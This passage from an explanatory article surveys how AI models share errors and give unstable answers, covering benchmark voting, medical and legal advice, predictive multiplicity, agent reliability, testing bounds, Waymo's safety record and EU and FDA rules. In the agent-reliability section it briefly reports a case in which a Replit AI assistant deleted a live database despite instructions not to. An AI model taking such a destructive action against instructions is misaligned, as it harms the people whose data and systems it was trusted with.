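A vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The vote scored lower partly because of these shared errors and partly because it gave the weakest models as much weight as the best one.

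### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Models may also respond similarly when there is no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers used another network to turn the answers into vectors, then measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

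In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these scores need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, but any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The lowest average scores between models are therefore no higher than one would expect for answers that express different ideas.

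Some of the effect remains, as between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. The figure was 61% in one of the original experiments, but that experiment compared answers from the same model. The river also appeared in 80.5% of 750 metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models. When they asked for something less predictable, the most effective prompts reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, averaged over 12 topics.

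Neither study compared the models with people, who have also likened time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that made this comparison on creative tasks and found that models' answers were much more alike than people's.

### Telling the causes apart

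Several causes can produce the same correlation, and each needs a different comparison to isolate it.

| Possible cause | Comparison that could isolate it |
|---|---|
| Shared training data | One architecture trained on separate data sets |
| Shared architecture | Different architectures trained on the same data |
| Training on another model's outputs | The same training with and without those outputs |
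| Hard or mislabelled questions | Checked answer keys, and people's errors on the same questions |
| Convergence of capable models | Models at several levels of ability that share none of the above |

Kim et al. and Goel et al. compared existing models, which differ in many ways at once. Two models with the same architecture may also come from the same pretrained network, and companies rarely publish their full training data. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, yet Kim et al. know of no published link between the two models.

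Controlled training can separate some of these causes. Chang and colleagues varied the training run and the data separately, and the run affected which requests a model refused much more than the data did. The evidence about training on other models' outputs is weaker. Jiang and colleagues mention it as a possible cause of similar answers but did not test it. Goel and colleagues excluded pairs of models from the same developer to limit the influence of such training, but a developer can also train on text from another company's model.

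Wrong answer keys make even perfect models appear to share errors. If 2% of the answers in a key are wrong, two models that are always right will both be marked wrong on that 2%, for giving the same answers. As models improve, these questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors, which can make better models look more alike. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that faulty questions outnumbered the reported errors of leading models on four benchmarks, including the school mathematics test GSM8K. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that new benchmarks can also inherit wrong keys from old ones.

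This probably explains little of Goel and colleagues' trend, because their models still made many real errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), an audit flagged 5.5% of the answers to estimation questions as possibly wrong, and removing them hardly reduced the shared error. Agreement among models also doesn't prove that an answer key is wrong. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes a manual check of three suspicious questions, which found independent evidence of a wrong key for only one.

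The format of a test can also add to the correlation. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, studied 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended mainly on one small model. Rotating the answer options reveals the preference because it stays with the letter when the answers move.

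The link between accuracy and shared errors fits the idea that capable models converge, but doesn't prove it. Models that approached the same correct picture of the world would agree more on right answers, but to agree on wrong ones they must also share a source of error, such as a misconception common in their training texts. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that harder questions explain little of the trend and that using a different architecture may not be enough to avoid it. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, so that later training may be part of the cause.

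## What does this mean for high-stakes use?

When a model advises a patient or assesses a defendant, its average score matters less than the answer that person gets. Researchers have measured how often small changes alter such answers in medicine and law, and how much the answers depend on which of several equally good models an organisation happens to use.

### Medical advice

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether how patients write affects the advice language models give them. They used 61 summaries of cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They made nine changes that should not affect treatment. Five were mechanical, such as typing errors, extra spaces or capital letters throughout. For the other four, a small language model swapped or removed the patient's gender, or rewrote the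 message in a more hesitant or more colourful style.

Four models answered every version, and the researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage the problem at home. The models sampled at random, so their advice also varied when the message stayed the same. After the researchers subtracted this variation, all nine changes still altered the advice. The effects ranged from 5.4 percentage points for capital letters to 12.9 for colourful language.

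Some of the new advice was dangerously wrong. In an extra 1.8% to 5.9% of the cases that clinicians had also judged, a model that had correctly advised against managing at home now recommended it. Overall accuracy did not change, so other answers must have improved by about as much.

In a second test, on 1,333 written cases, similar changes lowered the accuracy of the models' diagnoses by about 7 points. The average loss was nearly the same over several turns of conversation (7.6 points) as when the model read the whole case at once (7.5 points), although Gourabathina and colleagues argue that conversation makes the problem worse.

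Llama-3-8B, a small model, made four of the nine changes and classified all the advice, so its errors could affect the results. The colourful versions were also 10% to 15% longer and may have added information. All four tested models date from 2023 or 2024. Newer models are still sensitive to irrelevant text, as Zhang and colleagues found with GPT-5.5. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, models divided a medical resource between two patients and then saw the same case with one extra sentence. Their response depended on whether their first answer was still in the context.

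### Legal questions that divide judges

For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 model to summarise the facts and the best arguments for each side, and to change the names so that other models would not recognise the case. They then asked three leading models of the time which party should win, giving each model every summary 20 times at temperature 0. They counted a model as unstable on a question if it chose each party at least once.

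| Model | Unstable questions | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Even these figures are too low, because 20 attempts can miss a rare answer. A model that chooses the other party 1% of the time has an 82% chance of giving the same answer 20 times in a row.

A legal expert read pairs of answers in which a model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in the weight given to each argument. A lawyer who saw only one answer would therefore have no reason to suspect that the model could also reach the opposite conclusion.

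The questions were deliberately close, since the judges had disagreed about them and o1 had instructions to present both sides with equal strength. Routine cases would probably produce far fewer reversals. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) also points out that predicting the winner requires a model to weigh every issue in a case rather than interpret a single legal term. But courts have to decide close cases too, and they shouldn't do so by chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall that the Virginia Supreme Court removed a judge who had settled a child custody question by tossing a coin.

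### Equally accurate models, opposite decisions

Even a perfectly stable model can make arbitrary decisions if another equally accurate model would have decided differently. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) calls this predictive multiplicity and illustrates it with 100 data points in four equal groups, which could represent loan applicants with or without each of two features. A linear model, which adds up a weight for each feature and compares the total with a threshold, cannot classify all four groups correctly.

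| Applicants (25 in each group) | Repaid? | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Second feature only | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| First feature only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Both features | no | yes | no | no | no |

Every model is 75% accurate, but any two disagree about half of the applicants. Marx and colleagues define two measures of this disagreement. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if an organisation switched to one competing model, which is 50% here. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model would reverse the prediction, which is 100% here.

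When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. If the original model has an error rate R and competing models may have an error rate up to ε higher, this gives

discrepancy ≤ 2R + ε.

The limit is 50% for the models in the table, but only 2% if every model is 99% accurate. Arbitrary decisions are therefore most common where prediction is hard, as it is with human behaviour.

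Marx and colleagues studied COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants' records that researchers use to predict who will be arrested again. The best linear model was wrong on 32.7% of the records. Among models with an error rate at most one percentage point higher, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity was 44%. In a related dataset on violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

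These figures are worst cases, because the program searched for a competing model that would reverse each person's prediction. They show how many people's results could depend on the choice of model. When the researchers fitted 1,100 models in a more ordinary way, they found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, which are closer to what a developer would see by trying different settings.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often ordinary training reverses a decision. They trained 101 models on random resamples of the same data and calculated each person's self-consistency, the probability that two of the models agree. If B₀ models predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes", out of B in total, it is

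1 − 2B₀B₁/(B(B − 1)).

If 100 models split 90 to 10 on a person, two of them picked at random agree with probability 0.82. If they split evenly, the probability is about 0.5. In the COMPAS data, this probability was below 0.7 for about half of the people and about 0.5 for nearly a quarter. For that quarter, the prediction depended almost entirely on which model the developer happened to train.

This experiment used random forests, which combine many decision trees, and Marx and colleagues used linear models, which are simpler still. Neural networks have the same problem, as Summers and Dinneen showed with one-bit changes. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows that even models with identical yes-or-no answers can give the same person conflicting risk scores, which matters if a judge sees the score.

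### When everyone uses the same model

If every organisation used the same model, identical applicants would always get identical results, but they could not escape the model's mistakes by applying elsewhere.

Suppose that 1,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to three lenders, and that each lender's model wrongly refuses 10% of them. If the lenders share one model, all three refuse the same 100 people. If the models' errors are independent, all three refuse only about one person, although the total number of wrong refusals is still 300. Separately trained models would give a result in between, because they share many errors.

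Using different models therefore spreads errors more evenly across people without reducing the total. This helps people who can apply to several lenders, but a defendant appears before only one court, and a second model would help only if that court compared the two models' outputs.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by searching the web or changing a booking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It used 165 general assistance tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark.

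Each agent attempted every task five times. If p is its success rate on a task, its outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)².

A task contributes 1 to the consistency score if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. An agent that always fails would therefore get a perfect score, so the measure only makes sense alongside accuracy. Consistency was modest for all the models, and the newest ones were not reliably better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways, so their attempts vary more.

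Most agents coped well when the researchers simulated tool failures or renamed data fields. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble for many of them.

The study also asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, to test whether they could tell when they had failed. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks it rates at 80% confidence. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of all tasks could be well calibrated by rating every task at 80%, which would not help a user find the failures. The ratings help with that only if they are lower for failures than for successes. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, while the ability to separate failures from successes has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

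Overall, reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. The comparison between old and new models is not entirely fair, though, because Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran with their defaults. Some of the inconsistency in newer models may therefore come from random sampling. The study also used only two benchmarks, one with just 26 tasks, and they cover little of what agents do in practice.

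If an agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts and each attempt is independent, its chance of completing five tasks in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Such an agent can still be useful if someone checks its work, but it is riskier when nobody does, because some actions are hard to undo. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

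### What a test without failures can show

Suppose that a system passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million uses. A single failure in the 1,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

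Testing alone cannot confirm very low failure rates. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Confirming that rate by testing would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. Aircraft engineers therefore also rely on analysing the design, which is much harder with a neural network because nobody wrote its rules.

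The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble later use. Rewordings of the same question are not independent. If a developer tests ten questions in 100 wordings each, and results for the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 tests give about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 99 × 0.5), or 20, independent ones. The bound is then roughly 15% instead of 0.3%.

A network that rarely fails on random inputs may still fail on inputs very close to them. Adversarial perturbations can fool networks that random noise of the same size hardly affects, and someone looking for a failure needs to find only one.

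The bound can also become invalid after testing if the inputs change, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or patients start to describe their symptoms differently. If the developer retrains the network, the bound doesn't carry over to the new weights, even if the score stays the same. McCoy and colleagues' versions of BERT, for example, scored equally well but differed greatly on a new type of question. If a developer corrects the failures found by a test and then repeats it, a perfect result is weak evidence about new cases.

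### Waymo's crash record and the closed freeway

Waymo's driverless taxis have travelled far enough for researchers to measure their average safety well. Over more than 270 million miles, the company found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent US body, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*).

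That is about 64 crashes, enough to put the true rate between roughly 1.0 and 1.6 if chance is the only source of error. But the institute found that the advantage varied by city, with crash rates 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

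In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Sataua reports that, according to Waymo, there were no injuries or collisions. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

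A crash rate leaves out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash. It also barely changes when cars fail only in rare situations. If a car met a certain kind of road closure once in ten million miles and crashed every time, the overall rate would rise only from 1.28 to 1.38 per million miles, which is well within the uncertainty. Cars that run the same software may also repeat the same mistake, whereas human drivers are more likely to make different ones.

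California's decision and the crash statistics are therefore compatible. The cars can be much safer than human drivers on average and still handle a particular situation badly enough for a regulator to step in.

### What each safeguard fixes

No single safeguard deals with all of these problems.

| Safeguard | What it achieves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic replay | Reproduces a disputed answer exactly | Wrong answers, and changes caused by rewording |
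| Repeated identical tests | Reveal answers that vary from run to run | Errors that are the same every time |
| Tests with altered inputs | Reveal sensitivity to the chosen changes | Changes that nobody thought to test |
| Abstaining at small margins | Passes near-ties to a person | Confident errors |
| Training with several seeds | Reveals decisions that depend on chance in training | Errors that all the runs share |
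| Certified bounds | Rule out a changed answer within a stated distance | Larger changes, and answers that were wrong already |
| Human review | Can catch any type of error | Errors that look plausible |

Deterministic replay can hide instability if nobody uses the other tests. On a deterministic server, GPT-4o would have given the same answer all 20 times to each legal question. The 43% of cases that were unstable would have looked stable, although tiny rounding differences would still have decided which party the model favoured.

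Abstaining works best with several models. A single model's margin shows how far it is from changing its own answer, but another training run might give the opposite answer with an equally large margin. Cooper and colleagues therefore withheld a prediction unless about 85% of the models agreed (a self-consistency of 0.75). On a standard income dataset, the error rate was 17% for single models. For the group, it was 8% on the cases it answered and close to 40% on those it declined.

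This can leave many cases for people to decide. With the COMPAS data and random forests, the same threshold would exclude almost half the cases. Cooper and colleagues reduced abstentions by replacing each model with a majority vote of many models, but the error rate on the income data then rose to 14%. They leave the choice of threshold to each application, since a bank can pass more cases to its staff than an emergency service can.

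Human reviewers have limits too. In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), clinicians agreed only moderately about whether models' answers were safe (average Cohen's kappa 0.43), and they reported low confidence in 95.9% of their judgements of the models' reasoning. The pairs of sound but opposite legal analyses suggest that reviewers are more likely to notice an arbitrary decision if they can see how other runs or models answered the same question.

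### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). Providers must also declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use and protect the systems against attacks such as adversarial examples (summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*).

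These requirements do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act does not define an "appropriate" level in numbers. Technical standards are meant to fill in the details, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. The Act's wording also requires a consistent level of performance, not consistent answers to individuals. A system whose accuracy stayed at 90% while many individual answers changed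 could arguably comply.

The US Food and Drug Administration has guidance on retraining medical devices. Under its final guidance of December 2024, a manufacturer can ask the agency to authorise planned changes in advance. It must describe the changes, explain how it will test each new version and assess the risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that stay within it without applying again. Draft guidance from January 2025 also recommends that manufacturers report results for different groups of patients and monitor performance after release. Neither document is legally binding.

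Aircraft come under separate EU law, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has written its own guidance on machine learning. The second version, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. In it, the agency asks developers to examine the stability of the learning algorithm (whether small changes in the training data lead to a similar model) and verify the stability of the trained model (whether small changes in the input lead to similar outputs). In November 2025 the agency began consulting on more formal specifications.
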